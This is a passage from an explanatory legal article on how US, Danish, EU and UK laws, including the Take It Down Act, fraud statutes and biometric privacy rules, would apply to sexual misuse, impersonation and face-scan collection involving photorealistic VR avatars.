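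EFF, an American digital-rights group, fears that platforms will abandon encryption so that they can monitor private conversations. The Act exempts email but has no general exemption for encrypted messaging. However, platforms have to act only after someone reports a particular image, and the Act doesn't require them to scan messages in advance. But a company that can't read its users' messages can't search them for copies of a reported image, and it's unclear from the text whether such a company would have made "reasonable efforts". A company that encrypts calls between avatars could face the same uncertainty.

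### Three things Mark might do with a copied avatar

None of the prosecutions above involved a headset, so the points below are interpretations of the law rather than reports of how courts have applied it.

| What Mark does | Does the Take It Down Act reach it? |
|---|---|
| Publishes a saved sexual image of a colleague's photorealistic avatar | Yes, if the image is realistic enough and meets the other conditions |
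| Makes the avatar perform sexually in front of others, with no recording | Uncertain |
| Uses the avatar to obtain money | No, unless he threatens to publish intimate images |

The definition covers images made with any software, so it can include one saved from a headset. The harder question is whether a reasonable person could tell the image from an authentic one, since an odd smile or an obviously virtual room might give it away. Two of the enforcement cases suggest the authorities read this test broadly. CFAKE's name hinted that its images were fake, yet a judge found probable cause to believe the site was being used to break the law. Hernandez's albums allegedly included ordinary pictures that turned into nude ones, which would make the fakery fairly obvious. Neither decision is a trial verdict, so a defendant could still win on this point.

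The platform might have to remove a less realistic image even if Mark escaped prosecution, because the removal duty covers intimate images of identifiable people and doesn't repeat the requirement that a forgery look authentic. The duty is weak in that the platform only has to search for "identical" copies, so his colleague would have to report each new view of the avatar separately. If her avatar were a cartoon animal that didn't resemble her, the Act would probably not help her.

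A live performance isn't outside the Act just because no one records it. The Act's definition of an intimate image relies on the federal definition of a "visual depiction", which since 2008 has included transmitted data that can be converted into an image, "whether or not stored in a permanent format". The codes that a headset sends to draw a moving avatar fit that description well.

It is less clear whether Mark has "published" anything, because the Act doesn't define the word. A performance in a public VRChat world resembles a livestream, while one for a single friend in a private room is closer to a conversation. It is also unclear what the avatar has to be indistinguishable from. An avatar that everyone recognises as computer-made may fail the test if the comparison is with a film of the woman's real body, but a perfect copy of the avatar she normally controls would pass if the comparison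 is with that avatar.

The removal duty would hardly help her either way. The performance would be over by the time she filed a request, and the stored avatar might be fully clothed and so not an intimate image. She would need witnesses or the platform's records to prove what happened. If Mark altered his own headset so that only he saw her avatar undressed, he would not have published anything.

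The law is clearer on a realistic avatar of a real child in a sexually explicit performance, because the federal definition of child pornography uses the same wording about transmitted data. It is less clear when the child is invented. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-made abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The defendant in that case still faces charges of producing and distributing such images.

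Ordinary fraud law covers obtaining money by impersonation, whatever technology Mark uses. The Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes a closely similar case. David Anthony Sanchez posed as the streamer N3ON to the organisers of a cryptocurrency project, signed agreements in his name and sent them an AI imitation of his voice. They transferred about $260,000. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, neither of which is specific to deepfakes.

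If Mark used Daniel's avatar instead of a voice recording, prosecutors could also consider wire fraud, which covers schemes that use electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The federal definition of identifying information includes biometric data and any "other unique physical representation" of a person, which could well cover a photorealistic avatar. Even tricking the employee into sending a draft contract might count as wire fraud, because the US Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property since 1987.

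The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, is narrower. It bans falsely posing as a government body, a business or one of their officers, so it would cover a scammer posing as a company's chief financial officer but not one posing as someone's grandson. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. In September 2026 it was seeking comments on a different change, about online advertising's role in these scams.

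### Denmark, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images. Denmark's government has proposed a much broader right over a person's likeness, and the EU requires deepfakes to be labeled. British law is stricter than the Act on people who make sexual deepfakes for their own use.

| Approach | Status | Does it cover a live 3D likeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Danish right over one's face and voice | A proposal at the start of 2026, with a planned start date of 31 March | Probably, if the public can see it |
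| EU duty to label deepfakes | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Probably, outside purely personal use |
| Offences in England and Wales of making, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without consent | Sharing since January 2024, making and requesting since February 2026 | Uncertain |
| UK offence of supplying "nudification" tools | A proposal at the start of 2026 | Depends on what the tool is designed to make |

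Anyone relying on either proposal should check whether it has become law and in what form.

The Danish proposal would amend the country's Copyright Act so that people could object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. Protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The imitation wouldn't have to be sexual or cost anyone money, so Daniel could object to a copy of his avatar that just chatted with strangers. But the right concerns imitations made available to the public, so it might not cover one used in a private meeting with one colleague.

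Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, except in purely personal, non-professional use and a few other cases. The definition covers images, audio and video that resemble real people and falsely appear authentic, which seems broad enough to include a live avatar. Fraudsters will ignore this duty, and colleagues can't tell from a label on an honest employee's avatar who is controlling it. The article also requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That rule would be more useful if Daniel sent an AI agent to a meeting in his place.

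The law in England and Wales could cover Mark's first act, building a sexual double of his colleague and keeping it to himself. Making such an image of an adult without consent is now an offence, even if the maker never shares it. However, the image must look like a photograph or film. A court could treat the moving picture inside a headset as a film, or it might decide that a figure in a virtual room looks like neither. The proposed ban on supplying tools would avoid some of that problem by targeting the software before anyone uses it.

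### Who controls the face scan

Privacy law can apply before anybody misuses an avatar. Illinois has one of the strongest American laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell them why it is collecting the scan and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. The law excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face measurements that companies extracted from them. The law might therefore apply to an avatar built from someone's photographs.

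The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats a face scan as personal data, but its strictest rules on biometric data apply only when a company processes the data to identify someone uniquely. Those rules may not cover a scan used only to draw an avatar, but they do apply if the company also uses the scan to check who is wearing the headset. A company that tries to stop impostors can therefore take on heavier legal duties than one that doesn't check. This is a reason to run the check on the device, so that the company never receives the scan.

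Children's scans have some extra protection. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. In 2025, the FTC added biometric identifiers, such as facial templates, to the definition of personal information in the rule that implements the Act, and most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 don't get this protection. In the EU, when an online service relies on consent to process personal data, a parent must give it for children under 16, though each country can set that age as low as 13.

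The American rule applies to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know a user is under 13. If a ten-year-old scans their face while using a parent's account, the headset maker may take them for an adult and so have no reason to ask for the parent's consent.
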